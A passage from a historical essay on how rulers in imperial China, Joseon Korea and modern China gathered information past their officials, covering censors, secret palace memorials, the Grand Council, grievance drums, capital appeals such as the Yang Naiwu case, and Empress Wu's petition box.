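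A few days later Kangxi told the court that he made all appointments himself, whoever had made the recommendation, and that only about half of the people senior ministers recommended got a post. Guy considers his handling of the affair mature and skilful. Mingzhu had influenced appointments all over the empire, and a full inquiry could have discredited most of the people he had put forward. It would also have shown how many of the emperor's own appointments had been bought, so Kangxi had a personal reason to avoid it. No one tried to recover the money, and after Mingzhu's death his son used the fortune to back a losing candidate for the succession.

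Kangxi promoted Guo, who soon became head of the censorate. In 1689 Guo accused Gao Shiqi and two other scholars, Wang Hongxu and Chen Yuanlong. The three advised the emperor on literature and calligraphy in his private study and had orders to stay out of politics. Guo alleged that Gao had sold his influence and bought houses and estates with the proceeds. All three lost their posts.

### Who returned to office

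Guy lists what happened to everyone involved:

| Official | Position when accused | Dismissed | Return to office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Huang | Jin Fu's private secretary | 1688 | Died in prison |
| Jin Fu | Director of river works | 1688 | 1689, river works |
| Mingzhu | Grand secretary | 1688 | 1694, grain transport for the army |
| Chen Yuanlong | Scholar in the emperor's study | 1689 | 1691, the emperor's study |
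| Gao Shiqi | Scholar in the emperor's study | 1689 | 1694, the emperor's study |
| Wang Hongxu | Scholar in the emperor's study | 1689 | 1694, editor of the Ming history |
| Guo Xiu | Head of the censorate | 1689 | 1700, governor-general of Huguang |

Most of the accused were back within about five years, while their accuser waited eleven. The table overstates Mingzhu's recovery, and Guy's book revises some of the details. Jin Fu regained his rank after travelling with the emperor in 1689, but did not run the river works again until 1692. Mingzhu advised an army in 1690 and managed grain supplies in the Mongolian campaigns of 1696 and 1697, but never held another civil government post. Wang Hongxu later wrote in Mingzhu's epitaph that Mingzhu had kept his influence on a council of Manchu princes. That may be true, but Mingzhu no longer drafted the emperor's edicts, so the accusation removed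 him from the position that had made him a gatekeeper.

The accused returned mainly because Kangxi still needed them. Jin Fu understood the Yellow River better than any likely successor. Mingzhu belonged to the Manchu aristocracy that had conquered China, and the dynasty still depended on it. The scholars helped a foreign ruling house win over educated Chinese, and Kangxi was personally devoted to Gao. Qing law made their return easy, because dismissal could be temporary and an official could redeem it by later service. Chen Huang had no such protection. The emperor did not know him, and he had no degree to exempt him from beating. When Jin Fu got his old job back, he wrote a long memorial crediting Chen with many of the ideas behind his work.

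Guo had made enemies, and they used the same procedure against him. The governor of Shandong, Guo's home province, was himself facing a corruption charge when he produced a private letter in which Guo and three colleagues had recommended some local officials for promotion. The letter was genuine and probably improper. The Ministry of Personnel wanted Guo beaten, a punishment he could have avoided by paying, but Kangxi reduced the penalty to a five-rank demotion. The governor lost his post too, and Kangxi replaced him with Foron, whom Guo had accused two years earlier of belonging to Mingzhu's faction.

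In 1690 Foron charged Guo with concealing that he was the son of an anti-Manchu rebel. Guo answered in tears that the rebel was a distant relation, and that his own family had fled the man's uprising. Kangxi was inclined to believe him but suggested that he retire. Officials in Jiangsu then accused him of leaving a deficit in the treasury of his old district. They kept him under house arrest for a month and spent four days questioning local clerks before they cleared him. He returned to office only after going to greet the emperor's procession as it passed through Shandong, and Kangxi dismissed him for good in 1703.

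Guy argues that Kangxi could hardly have banned accusations against Guo without weakening the censorate, and that sending him home may have been a kindness. The argument has some merit, but Kangxi could have protected Guo without a ban. He could have required Foron to prove the family connection before Guo lost anything, and he did not have to give Foron the province where Guo's family lived. When Kangxi invited hearsay in 1687, he had also promised to turn the charge back on any censor found to be acting from a grudge. He never gave censors similar protection against grudges held by the people they had accused.

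### Reports in locked boxes

Ordinary memorials passed through several offices, and the grand secretaries read them and drafted replies before the emperor decided. A memorial complaining about a grand secretary would therefore go through that secretary's own office. From the 1690s Kangxi asked a few trusted people to write to him privately. Many were bondservants, hereditary servants of his household, who ran the imperial textile factories in the south. They reported on harvests, rice prices and the behaviour of local officials.

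Wang Hongxu also became one of Kangxi's informants. Guy notes that thirty-three of his secret reports turned up in the palace archives in the early twentieth century. In 1707 Kangxi, who had earlier dismissed Wang for corruption, asked him to find out discreetly who had been buying children in Suzhou and warned that Wang would suffer if anyone heard about it.

Kangxi's son, the Yongzheng emperor (1722–35), turned this private habit into a system. He gave the senior officials of every province and many lower-ranking ones, more than a thousand people in all, the right to send palace memorials. Harvard's *Palace Memorial XF 10.9.17* (2021) describes the memorials as a secret channel for urgent and sensitive matters and for the personal relationship between emperor and official. According to The World of Chinese's *Court Confidential*, Yongzheng's replies encouraged officials to report as much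 damaging information as they could.

The sender of a secret report wrote it himself or had someone he trusted write it. His own servant or soldier then carried it to the palace, often in a locked box to which only the sender and the emperor had keys. The emperor opened it, wrote comments on the report in red ink and sent it back by the same messenger. The sender read the comments and then had to return the report, so that nobody outside the palace kept papers in the emperor's handwriting.

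Officials who reported secretly were much better protected than censors, who made their accusations in public. Secret reports also let the emperor compare accounts. A governor, his deputy and the provincial judge might all write about the same harvest without knowing what the others had written. If the governor reported plenty and the other two reported hunger, the emperor knew somebody was lying or badly informed, and he could ask a fourth person. A gatekeeper who wanted to keep bad news from him would have had to win over all of these people without being sure who they were.

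Palace memorials also provided better information about the provinces. *Corpse Admonition* (Chan 2017) says that most censors knew about provincial affairs only from hearsay in the capital, and that some revealed the contents of their reports to colleagues, whereas a provincial judge lived among the people he was writing about. But an official falsely accused in a secret report might never learn of the accusation, and so be unable to defend himself. Comparing the reports also depended on the emperor, who had to read them, remember what each person had said and notice the contradictions. Yongzheng worked at this late into the night, which few rulers would do.

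In 1723 Yongzheng put the supervising secretaries, who had been independent during the Ming, under the censorate. Chan says he regarded their independence as a limit on his own power. After that, censors were supposed to report mainly on other officials and no longer on the emperor's mistakes.

### The Grand Council

The secret reports were so successful that even Yongzheng could not deal with all of them alone. Around 1730 he formed a small group of trusted ministers to manage the money and supplies for a war in the north-west. Under his son, the Qianlong emperor, this group became the Grand Council, which met the emperor almost every day and handled his most important business.

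*Monarchs and Ministers*, Beatrice Bartlett's 1991 history of the Grand Council, explains that secrecy helped the council grow. Officials outside it could hardly object to powers that no public document defined. The dynasty's published statutes had no entry for the council until 1818, nearly ninety years after it began, and even then described it only briefly.

After the emperor wrote his comments on a palace memorial, it went to the council. Clerks there copied it for reference or for the departments that had to act on it, according to the National Palace Museum in Taipei, which holds many of the papers. They also entered the memorial and the emperor's reply in a register, as described in Harvard's *Entry in the Grand Council Record Book* (2021). If the reply required an order, the councillors could send one as a "court letter", which Academia Sinica's *Court Letter* defines as an edict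 sent in the council's name and not through the Grand Secretariat. In time the councillors also read incoming reports, summarised them and suggested replies.

Palace memorials had started as a way to bypass the ministers who handled the emperor's papers, but a new group of ministers, the council, now handled the memorials. The council made the system workable and gave it an excellent archive. However, a councillor who wanted to control what the emperor knew was better placed than Mingzhu had been, because he also received the secret reports.

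Court letters also bypassed the supervising secretaries, who could return a faulty edict only if it came to their offices. In 687 Liu Yizhi had protested that an order was not an edict if it had skipped the two reviewing departments. Eleven centuries later, bypassing such review was a normal way to send important orders. In *Settled Institutions and Tensions in Thought*, Sun Ming (2020) argues that the move from routine to palace memorials, and from the Grand Secretariat to the Grand Council, pushed censors to the margins of government.

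### Heshen and the censor

Heshen was a young Manchu guardsman who caught Qianlong's attention in the mid-1770s. He joined the Grand Council in 1776, at about 26, and accumulated offices and an enormous fortune over the next two decades. His son later married the emperor's favourite daughter.

Censors could still damage Heshen's associates. In 1782 Qian Feng accused Heshen's friend Guotai, the governor of Shandong, of corruption that had emptied local treasuries. Qianlong sent Heshen, Qian Feng and other officials to investigate. The first treasury seemed to hold all its silver, but Qian Feng noticed that the ingots were not the standard government kind. Guotai had borrowed them from merchants for the inspection. Qian Feng invited the merchants to collect their silver, which left the treasury nearly empty. Qianlong ordered Guotai to kill himself. If Qian Feng had stayed in Beijing, as an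 accuser normally would have, Heshen would probably have reported that nothing was missing.

In 1786 the censor Cao Xibao attacked Heshen indirectly by accusing his steward, Liu Quan, of using his master's power to enrich himself and of keeping a house, clothes and carriages far above a servant's station. Accusing the steward was presumably safer than accusing Heshen, and the evidence was in plain view. According to the draft official history of the Qing, compiled after the dynasty fell, the plan failed because an official from Cao's home area heard about it and sent a warning to Heshen, who was with the emperor at the summer palace. Heshen had Liu pull down the house and hide everything else.

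When the memorial arrived, Qianlong questioned Heshen, who said he kept his servants under strict control and asked for a thorough inquiry. Officials took Cao to Liu's house, where there was nothing left to see. Cao admitted he had been rash and said he had only wanted to help Heshen stop a small problem from growing. He then had to apologise for that explanation too. Qianlong wrote that he would not govern by suspicion or condemn people on baseless talk. He let Cao keep working, but with a formal dismissal on his record. Cao died in 1792.

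Qianlong's principle was decent and would usually have protected innocent people. Kangxi had faced the same difficulty in 1687 and concluded that he would never hear about bribery if he insisted on proof. The two emperors had much the same censorate, and Cao had at least as much legal right to speak as Guo. The main difference was that Kangxi already distrusted Mingzhu and wanted someone to accuse him, while Qianlong trusted Heshen and treated the accusation as an error to correct.

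The secret reports should have made up for this, since officials all over the empire could write to Qianlong without going through a censor. But Heshen reportedly required them to send the Grand Council a duplicate of every report. The best evidence is an order that Qianlong's successor issued within days of Qianlong's death. He told officials to send their reports directly to him, banned duplicates to the council, and forbade officials to tell the councillors beforehand what they would report. The order doesn't show how many officials had complied with Heshen's demand, but its urgency suggests that some had.

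A duplicate that Heshen could read removed the sender's protection, since he would know who had complained about him. It also made comparing reports useless. An emperor can catch a lie by comparing independent reports, but if all the senders know that Heshen will read what they write, they will all leave him out and their reports will agree.

### After Qianlong

Qianlong gave up the throne in 1796 so as not to reign longer than his grandfather Kangxi, but he kept control of the government, and Heshen stayed with him. The new Jiaqing emperor could do nothing against Heshen while his father lived. Qianlong died in early February 1799. Toyooka Yasufumi notes in *The Jiaqing Reforms of 1799 Reconsidered* that the old emperor had been ill since the end of the previous year and had stopped taking part in decisions, though he still celebrated the New Year with his court two days before his death.

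Wang Niansun, a supervising secretary, and others quickly submitted accusations against Heshen. Jiaqing arrested Heshen within a week of Qianlong's death and forced him to kill himself before the end of the month. The list of his crimes included holding back reports from armies fighting rebels. The authorities also confiscated Liu Quan's property, worth more than 200,000 ounces of silver. Seven years after Cao's death, Jiaqing declared that Cao had been right and gave him a higher rank.

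Heshen's fall closely resembled Wei Zhongxian's in 1627, when accusations also succeeded as soon as the emperor who trusted him was dead. Many people at the time blamed Qianlong for favouring Heshen. Sun thinks this focus on character has drawn attention away from the institutions, which had already left censors with little influence. The timing supports Qianlong's critics, because the same institutions removed Heshen within days once the emperor wanted him gone. But the Grand Council had also made Qianlong's misplaced trust more dangerous, by giving one favourite a chance to see the reports that might have corrected it. Jiaqing evidently thought so too, because he banned the duplicates.

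In their annotated translation of Jiaqing's edicts, Aihara and Toyooka (2022) write that his changes began what contemporaries called a "renewal". He promised to listen to criticism and made it easier for ordinary subjects to appeal to the capital. He punished few of Heshen's associates, however, hoping that officials would be loyal to him once Heshen was gone. Hong Liangji, a scholar who had worked on the official record of Qianlong's reign, wrote a long letter demanding that the emperor punish the whole clique. Chan explains that Hong had no advisory post and knew that the emperor would not normally see his letter. He therefore circulated it among friends and sent a copy to one of the emperor's brothers.

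The letter reached Jiaqing, who was already receiving many groundless accusations from censors. He was furious and sent Hong into exile. He pardoned him within months, but Hong never held office again. Chan cites research by Lin Qian and Ju Hua, who found that no censor spoke up about corrupt officials or political scandals between 1800 and 1810. Complete silence from more than forty censors for ten years is hard to believe, but a sharp drop in criticism would be easy to understand, since they had just seen the emperor ask for criticism and then exile Hong for offering it.

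## The grievance drum and appeals to the capital: China and Korea

Only officials could submit censorial impeachments or palace memorials. A farmer whom a magistrate had robbed or wrongly jailed could appeal to the magistrate's superiors, but they might well be the magistrate's friends. For people like the farmer, Chinese governments kept a drum near the palace. When someone beat it, the official on duty was supposed to take down the complaint and report it to the emperor.

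### Who could strike the drum

*A Study on the Shinmoongo System* (Kim Young-ju, 2007) traces the Chinese drum back to the Jin dynasty (265–420). According to *Hot Potatoes* (Qiang Fang, 2009), complaints to the ruler began as an informal practice, and the Tang dynasty was the first to make them an institution, with gradual, jumping and direct appeals. A gradual appeal went up one level at a time, starting with the local magistrate. A jumping appeal skipped a level, usually because the complainant distrusted the official who should have heard it. A direct appeal went to the emperor, and the complainant could make it by beating the drum, stopping the imperial carriage or submitting a written statement.

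Tang law punished both complainants and officials. A person who made a jumping appeal received forty strokes of the light stick, as did the official who accepted it. Someone who struck the drum with a false complaint received eighty strokes of the heavy stick. But an official who refused a case he should have heard also faced a beating, and a worse one if the complainant had struck the drum. In 685 the government of Empress Wu ordered the drum left unguarded, presumably because the guards had been keeping people away from it. A censor was to take the complaint whenever the drum sounded.

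The founder of the Ming put his drum outside the main palace gate in 1368, with a censor on duty every day. People could strike it if they had suffered a grave injustice or if local and provincial officials had refused to act, but not over ordinary quarrels about land or marriage. Anyone who obstructed a complainant faced death. Under the Qing, Human Rights Watch notes, the drum stood outside the offices of the censorate and of the gendarmerie, which policed the capital. Qing law punished a jumping appeal with fifty light strokes and a false direct appeal with a hundred heavy ones, but it excused a direct appeal that proved true.

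The last rule exposed complainants to the same risk as Qing censors who reported hearsay. If the emperor sent the complaint to friends of the accused official, those friends could have an honest person beaten for lying.

### Why rulers kept it

Many of the complaints were trivial. In 993 a man from the capital region beat the drum because his servant had lost a pig. Emperor Taizong of the Song dynasty gave him a thousand coins in compensation and told his chief ministers that it was ridiculous for him to hear such things. But he added that a ruler who governed the whole empire in this spirit would leave nobody wronged.

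Fang argues that rulers disliked the complaints but were afraid to stop them. Confucian thinkers taught that the people were the foundation of the state, and that heaven responded to how a ruler treated them. An unheard grievance might therefore bring a drought or a flood, so emperors tended to accept even illegal appeals. Complainants considered appealing a natural right, however little it achieved. In *I'll Take It All the Way to Beijing* (1988), Jonathan Ocko quotes an official who blamed the droughts and famines of the late 1870s and early 1880s on countless cases in which people could not appeal and nobody impeached the officials at fault.

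Appeals also brought emperors news that governors had little interest in reporting. They are useful in this way even if most are false or petty, as long as someone in the capital can pick out the serious ones.

### The opening of 1799

The Jiaqing emperor badly needed such news when he took control of the government in 1799 and removed Heshen. The National Palace Museum describes the peace he inherited as superficial, with widespread official corruption and popular resentment. A rebellion was under way in central China, and one of its captured leaders had told his interrogators that officials had driven people to revolt.

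The Jiaqing emperor made it harder for officials in Beijing to turn away a capital appeal, a complaint carried to the imperial capital after local officials had refused or misjudged it. Alford (1984), in *Of Arsenic and Old Laws*, explains that before 1799 the receiving offices could reject an appeal outright. After that, they had to submit it to the emperor or send it back to the governor of the province it came from. Toyooka, Aihara and colleagues, in *Primary Studies on the Jiaqing Reforms*, regard the changes Jiaqing began in 1799 as the basis for much of nineteenth-century Qing policy.

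More people came to Beijing, and by the late Qing each major province had over a hundred capital appeals a year. Each appeal could require a senior official to bring witnesses long distances and reopen a case several years old. Provincial officials were already behind with their ordinary work. In 1807 the governor of Jiangxi found 695 unresolved lawsuits in his own office and a total of more than 1,600 in the main provincial offices. These delays gave people a reason to appeal in Beijing, but officials there sent most of their cases back to the same overloaded provincial offices.

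Governors often passed a returned case to the officials who had already judged it, usually on the grounds that those officials knew it best. The same officials also had the most to lose if somebody found a mistake.

In 1882 the court said that timid officials in the capital had misunderstood Jiaqing. He had wanted them to accept every serious case, partly to learn about life in the provinces, but to deal quickly with minor ones. The officials had reason to be timid, because rejecting a true complaint could get them into trouble, while forwarding everything was fairly safe.

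### Yang Naiwu and Xiao Baicai

Alford's study reconstructs the best-known capital appeal of the period. In November 1873 Ge Pinlian, an assistant in a bean-curd shop, died after a short illness in Yuhang, a district of Zhejiang province. People called his wife Xiao Baicai, or "Little Cabbage". The couple had rented a room from Yang Naiwu, a scholar who had passed the second of the three main imperial examinations and made a living by writing legal documents. Yang and Xiao Baicai had often talked and eaten together, which caused gossip. He had also annoyed the local magistrate, Liu Xitong, by pointing out his mistakes.

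Ge's mother asked Liu to find out why her son had died. Liu should have supervised the examination of the body, but he sent his coroner and a watchman. The two men argued over whether Ge had been poisoned and forgot to clean the silver needles they used to test for poison. The needles came out discoloured. The coroner reported that Ge had died of poisoning, though he could not say which poison. Liu's staff then tortured Xiao Baicai until she confessed and said that Yang had put her up to it.

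A magistrate could not carry out a death sentence himself, so the case went up through several compulsory reviews. The prefect in Hangzhou was supposed to investigate afresh, but he had Yang tortured until Yang confessed to buying arsenic from a druggist called Qian Baosheng. Officials found a druggist called Qian Tan, who said he had never used the other name or done business with Yang. A local scholar persuaded him to support the confession, hinting that he would suffer if he refused. The prefect never questioned Qian in person.

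The provincial judicial commissioner approved the verdict based on the case papers. The governor, Yang Changjun, sent a junior official to make secret inquiries, but the official did not want to offend him and confirmed everything. The governor then recommended executing both prisoners and proudly told the Ministry of Punishments that his subordinates had solved the case without excessive torture.

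In May 1874 Yang wrote an appeal, and his sister took it to the censorate in Beijing. In it he withdrew his confession but also accused several other people, including the magistrate's son, whose name he got wrong. The censorate returned the case to the governor, who returned it to the prefect. The prefect questioned two witnesses and concluded that his own original judgment had been right. Yang's wife then appealed to the judicial commissioner, who refused to reopen the case.

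In October she took a second, more detailed appeal to the gendarmerie, which passed it to the throne. The court ordered the governor to re-examine the case, and he appointed a committee of five officials from his own province. Both prisoners now told the committee that their confessions were false. The committee reported that it could not reach a conclusion, and the governor told the court that the original verdict stood.

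### From Zhejiang to Beijing

The second appeal had at least attracted attention. *Shenbao*, a Shanghai newspaper with Chinese editors and a British owner, asked why the committee had met in private and why nobody had let Yang confront the druggist. The paper's office was in the city's foreign-run settlement, where Qing officials could not easily silence it. Its questions were good ones, though it exaggerated at times and probably wanted to sell more copies.

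In May 1875, the court appointed Hu Ruilan, who supervised education in Zhejiang, as special commissioner after a censor asked it to take the case away from the governor. Xiao Baicai repeated her confession to him, while Yang stood by his denial. Hu upheld the verdict in November.

Bian Baoquan, another censor, pointed out that Hu was a close friend of the governor. He added that even independent commissioners had stopped finding fault with provincial officials, because they arrived with few staff and had to rely on the people they were investigating. Weng Tonghe, junior vice-president of the Ministry of Punishments, asked for the file and had to reprimand an archivist before he got all of it. He noticed that the officials were more confident than their evidence justified. As he lay dying, Ge had supposedly handed his wife a thousand coins for medicine, six to ten weeks' wages for a man in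 his job.

Weng and his colleagues disagreed about whether to embarrass the governor. They compromised on a memorial that criticised nobody and asked for a retrial on the grounds that a wife's murder of her husband threatened public morals. The court worried that other prisoners would ask for the same thing and overload the ministry, so it refused and gave the case back to Hu.

In December 1875, eighteen officials from Zhejiang who worked in Beijing succeeded in getting a retrial. In their memorial, they praised every official involved in the case and blamed Xiao Baicai for deceiving them all. They then listed the mistakes one by one and argued that if such worthy men could be misled, the case had to be retried in the capital. This was very unfair to Xiao Baicai, but it let the court order a retrial without accusing anyone powerful, and the court did so within days.

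The governor protested, then delayed for about a year. He sent witnesses who knew nothing about the case and tried to withhold two important ones. The druggist died before he could travel, and many people suspected suicide.

On 22 January 1877 officials opened Ge's coffin at a temple in Beijing. The flesh had gone, so a team led by an eighty-year-old retired coroner examined the bones. Most were yellowish white. According to the examiners' manual, poison would have turned parts of the skeleton greenish black, and they agreed that Ge had died of illness. Magistrate Liu, who was present, tried to argue and then accepted the finding.

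### The punishments

The ministry recommended sentences for seventeen people, and the court approved all of them on 30 March. Liu received permanent hard labour in the far north-east. The governor, Hu, the prefect and several other officials lost their posts. The coroner was beaten and then jailed for two years, and Ge's mother was jailed for four years for her false accusation.

The ministry also punished the victims. It cleared Yang and Xiao Baicai of adultery and murder, but sentenced Yang to a hundred blows for improper behaviour and for accusing innocent people in his appeal. It also refused to restore his degree. Xiao Baicai got eighty blows, partly for the false accusation she had made under torture. She spent the rest of her life in a Buddhist nunnery. Yang reportedly became an editor at *Shenbao*.

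The five officials who had reached no conclusion were not punished. Their caution had left two innocent people under sentence of death, but they had reported nothing false. Liu and Hu never held office again, but the governor returned to government service within about two years, thanks to a powerful general, and later governed another province.

### What overturned the verdict

The fresh examination decided the case but was not very reliable. Alford says modern science has not settled whether arsenic would have left the marks the coroners looked for, and that Ge's symptoms fit both arsenic poisoning and cholera. The coroners may also have known which answer would please the court. Ding Baozhen, a governor-general, complained at the time that the bones of a man dead for years could not outweigh the judgment of skilled officials. He was right to doubt the bones, but those officials had relied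 on dirty needles, torture and a druggist who at first denied everything, so the convictions were unsafe whatever killed Ge.

The magistrate, the prefect and the governor all had good reasons to protect the verdict. Qing law could punish a magistrate's superiors along with him for his errors, so the prefect and the governor would suffer if a case they had approved collapsed. Overturning a conviction also left them with an unsolved murder, which was bad for their careers. The punishments were meant to make reviewers careful, but they probably made them less willing to find errors.

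Yang's two appeals failed when the governor's own people investigated them. The case progressed only when people outside the province's administration kept asking questions. Their motives were mixed. Alford suggests that the Zhejiang officials may have wanted to get rid of Liu, and that people at court wanted to discipline governors who had grown too independent during the rebellions of the previous decades. Still, without Yang's appeals, they would have had much less basis for their questions.

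Yang wrote petitions for a living, held a degree, and had relatives who could travel to Beijing twice, yet he spent more than three years in custody. Most complainants had few of these advantages. The censor Wang Xin, who wanted harsher punishments for the governor and Hu, told the court in 1877 that for years no appeal from the provinces had led Beijing to overturn a major case.

In 1882 the court changed the procedure after Bian Baodi, the governor of Hunan, argued that senior officials had too many minor appeals to handle the serious ones properly. Minor cases would go to independent local supervisors, while major ones would still go to the province, but only to the governor or the judicial commissioner, who had to send regular reports giving reasons for their decisions. This requirement was sensible, because Yang's appeals had twice failed on a bare statement that the verdict stood. It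 is unclear how far governors complied, and the people reviewing a case still belonged to the administration that had decided it.

### Korea's drum

King Taejong of Korea set up a drum of his own in 1401, soon after the Joseon dynasty came to power. Kim Young-ju writes that people could use it to raise personal grievances, make proposals about public matters and report crimes against the state. It was also supposed to stop them from crowding round the king's sedan chair or taking their complaints to the wrong office.

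From 1420, under Taejong's son Sejong, the drum dealt mainly with personal grievances. Sejong also barred people from accusing the magistrate who governed them. They could still complain of a wrong they had suffered themselves, according to *Change of Petition System in the Early Joseon Dynasty* (2023), which describes how striking the drum became an administrative procedure:

1. The complainant first took the case to the responsible government department and then to the inspector-general's office, and obtained a stamped rejection from each.
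2. The complainant gave these papers and a written complaint to the duty officer at the State Tribunal, where the drum hung.
3. Once the officer had accepted the papers, the complainant beat the drum.
4. The complaint went through the royal secretariat to the king.
5. If the king sent it to a department, the department had five days to deal with it or explain the delay.

The drum sounded only after the paperwork was complete and an official had decided to accept the complaint. An official could block a complaint without refusing it, by failing to stamp the rejection that the petitioner needed in order to proceed. The government later stopped requiring the department's rejection, which must have helped, but it still required one from the inspector-general's office.

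The five-day limit improved on the Chinese system, under which Yang's case had dragged on for years. However, the five days began only after the complaint had reached the king, and most of the obstacles came earlier. Kim Young-ju lists the distance to the capital, the written steps, the heavy punishment for improper use and the restrictions on complaining about a superior. The drum restrained some governors and magistrates, but powerful officials also used it for their own ends.

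### Gongs and royal processions

Koreans who could not get through the paperwork began to strike gongs near the king. Kim Young-ju dates the practice to after the drum was abolished and connects it with a 1468 decision to allow complaints against officials who broke the law. Slaves who worked in government offices then started to inform on their superiors. The *Change of Petition System* study puts more weight on the drum's tedious procedure. Both probably mattered, one in starting the practice and the other in spreading it.

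A petitioner could strike a gong without an official stamp, and the king could hear it before anyone had read or summarised the complaint. But guards arrested the petitioner, and officials questioned them, often with a beating, before reporting the grievance. Governments never managed to stop the practice, so they heard the complaints while trying to steer people back to the official channel. King Yeongjo restored the grievance drum in 1771.

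The best chance to reach the king was when he left the palace. Kim Moonsik (2008), in *Royal Visits and Protocols in the Joseon Dynasty*, gives the average number of outings a year for each king:

| King | Reign | Outings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Injo | 1623–49 | 4.5 |
| Hyojong | 1649–59 | 10.9 |
| Sukjong | 1674–1720 | 6.6 |
| Yeongjo | 1724–76 | 17.5 |
| Jeongjo | 1776–1800 | 25.3 |

Many of these outings stayed inside the capital. Jeongjo's 66 trips to royal tombs were more useful to country people. Almost half were to the grave of his father, whom Jeongjo's grandfather had put to death. Kim Moonsik explains that Jeongjo wanted to restore his father's honour, display his troops and win popular loyalty. Hearing petitions was at first a by-product, but it suited the aim of winning loyalty very well, and Jeongjo relaxed the rules on what people could complain about.

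The historian Han Sang-kwon counted 4,427 petitions in the records of Jeongjo's reign, 3,092 written and 1,335 made by striking a gong. That is only about 180 a year for a population of several million, but a magistrate could no longer be sure that a grievance from his district would stay there. Kim Young-ju concludes that the drum, the gong and the other channels together strengthened the king and weakened his officials.

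Processions were limited as a check because the king chose when and where to travel. A later king who stayed at home would have closed the channel without formally abolishing it. Another weakness was that officials still investigated the complaints, as in China.

### China's letters and visits

China's present government has a petition system called *xinfang*, or "letters and visits", which dates from the early years of Communist rule. People can write, telephone, complain online or go in person to offices at every level from the county to Beijing. Zhang (2009), in *Why the Chinese Public Prefer Administrative Petitioning over Litigation*, warns against treating *xinfang* as a direct descendant of the capital appeal. Qing appeals were part of the judicial system, whereas the letters-and-visits offices are not courts, and no law specified exactly how they should handle complaints.

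Zhang estimates that between 1996 and 2004 people filed perhaps four or five million petitions a year against government bodies, but only about a hundred thousand lawsuits. He argues that people petitioned more often even though petitions very rarely solved the problem and lawsuits were much more likely to succeed. In a well-known 2004 survey, the political scientist Yu Jianrong found that about two petitioners in a thousand had got their problem solved. The survey covered people who were still petitioning in Beijing, so it left out anyone who had succeeded and gone home. The true rate was probably higher, but it would still be low even if it were several times higher.

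Petitioning could also be dangerous. Zhang describes protests against local fees in Ningxiang county, Hunan, in 1998 and 1999, in which one farmer died in a clash with government forces. The protesters then petitioned the provincial capital and Beijing. The dead man's family received 60,000 yuan, about $7,500, but nine protest organisers went to prison for two to six years, and the government did nothing about the fees.

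The 2005 regulations, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *'Abuses Rife' in Complaints System*, already barred any organisation or individual from retaliating against petitioners. But for years the central government also ranked provinces by how many of their residents came to Beijing to complain outside the proper channels. Local officials could improve the figures by solving problems or by stopping people from travelling, and stopping them was often quicker. The government dropped the rankings in 2013. Chen's *Petitioning*, written after the rules changed again in 2022, still describes local authorities sending security men to intercept petitioners, sometimes before they have left their own county.

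The 2022 regulation is meant to improve how officials handle a first complaint, and to reduce repeat petitions and petitions that skip a level. Officials who retaliate, or who pass an accusation on to the person accused, can be punished. Chen reports that the authorities received about 890,000 complaints in 2021. Earlier estimates exceeded ten million a year, but they may have counted different things, so the gap is weak evidence that people had less to complain about. The 2021 figure also does not show how many petitioners got a remedy.

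There is a reasonable case for discouraging petitioners from skipping levels, because an office in Beijing cannot investigate every demolished house in the country. Bian Baodi made much the same argument in 1882. But this approach works only if the local office is willing to act. Petitioners who follow the rules must first take their complaint to local officials, who, as Chen points out, may reject it because it threatens their own interests.

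## Petitions read by the ruler: Tang China, Japan and Prussia

Someone who struck the grievance drum still depended on officials to record the complaint, pass it on and investigate it. Some rulers tried to bypass those officials by reading petitions themselves, including Empress Wu in seventh-century China, the shogun Tokugawa Yoshimune in eighteenth-century Japan, and Frederick the Great in Prussia.

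### The bronze box of 686

China had locked boxes for complaints before the Tang dynasty. *Ancient Snitches* (Sun, 2023) describes one that Zhao Guanghan, an official of the Han dynasty (206 BC–AD 220), used against corrupt officials and the clans who worked with them. It had a small opening at the top, and only the official with the key could take a letter out. *A Factual Study on China's Ancient Petition Box System* (Yang and Liu, 1998) credits the Liang dynasty of the sixth century with the first regular system of this kind, which was meant to get letters to the ruler without anyone holding them up.

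Two years before Wu set up her box in 686, rebels under Xu Jingye had risen against her at Yangzhou. The historian Sima Guang, writing in the eleventh century, describes a bronze vessel with four compartments, though some accounts speak of four separate boxes. Each compartment had its own colour and took a different kind of letter:

| Side | Colour | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| East | Green | Writings from people seeking office |
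| South | Red | Criticism of the government |
| West | White | Grievances |
| North | Black | Omens, military matters and secret plots |

Wu put one of her remonstrance officials in charge of the box. According to Sima Guang, this official accepted a letter only after another official had vouched for the writer. Sun calls the reports anonymous, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

Informers could also go to Wu in person. Local officials had to give them horses and the rations of a fifth-rank official, and were not allowed to ask what they planned to tell her. She received even farmers and woodcutters. Sun explains that she promoted informers whose reports proved true and did not punish those whose reports were false, so an informer had a good chance of a reward and risked nothing. Sun thinks Wu accepted many false reports in order to hear from the whole country.

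Her chief investigators, Zhou Xing and Lai Junchen, took advantage of this by keeping several hundred men to denounce people. When they wanted to ruin someone, they had accusations sent in from several places at once, all with the same details. The Yongzheng emperor later treated agreement between separate reports as a sign of truth, but these reports agreed because the investigators had coordinated them. To complete the case, they tortured the accused into confessing. The chief minister Liu Yizhi was one of many senior officials who died after an informer's report.

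Informing also became the surest way to see Empress Wu. When a rival falsely accused the elderly chief minister Wei Xuantong of disloyalty, a colleague advised Wei to denounce somebody so that he could defend himself at the resulting audience. Wei refused, and Wu had him put to death.

By tradition, the box's designer became one of its victims. Sun names him as Yu Baojia, but a Tang anecdote preserved in the tenth-century collection *Taiping guangji* calls him Yu Sixuan. In the anecdote, no other craftsman could make what Wu wanted. Soon after he succeeded, somebody used the box to accuse him of making the wheeled blades with which Xu Jingye's rebels had killed many government soldiers. He confessed under questioning and was executed. The charge is plausible, since a skilled metalworker would have been useful to the rebels, but the story appears among the collection's tales of retribution,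 and the facts may have been changed to fit the moral.

Wu did sometimes doubt the charges. *A Flourishing Age* (Zhang Yuan, 2009) quotes a conversation from 697, after both investigators, Zhou and Lai, were dead. She told her attendants that when a treason case had looked suspicious, she had sent people close to her to question the prisoners. They had brought back confessions in the prisoners' own handwriting, so she had stopped doubting. But she had heard of no more treason since the two investigators died, and she wondered whether the earlier victims had been innocent. The official Yao Yuanchong replied that most of them had been, and that her messengers had been too afraid for their own safety to contradict the investigators.

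Sima Guang was critical of Wu, but he wrote that she judged people well and quickly dismissed those who proved incompetent. She was also willing to check what she read, but her messengers failed because they could have been charged next if they contradicted the investigators.

### The shogun's key

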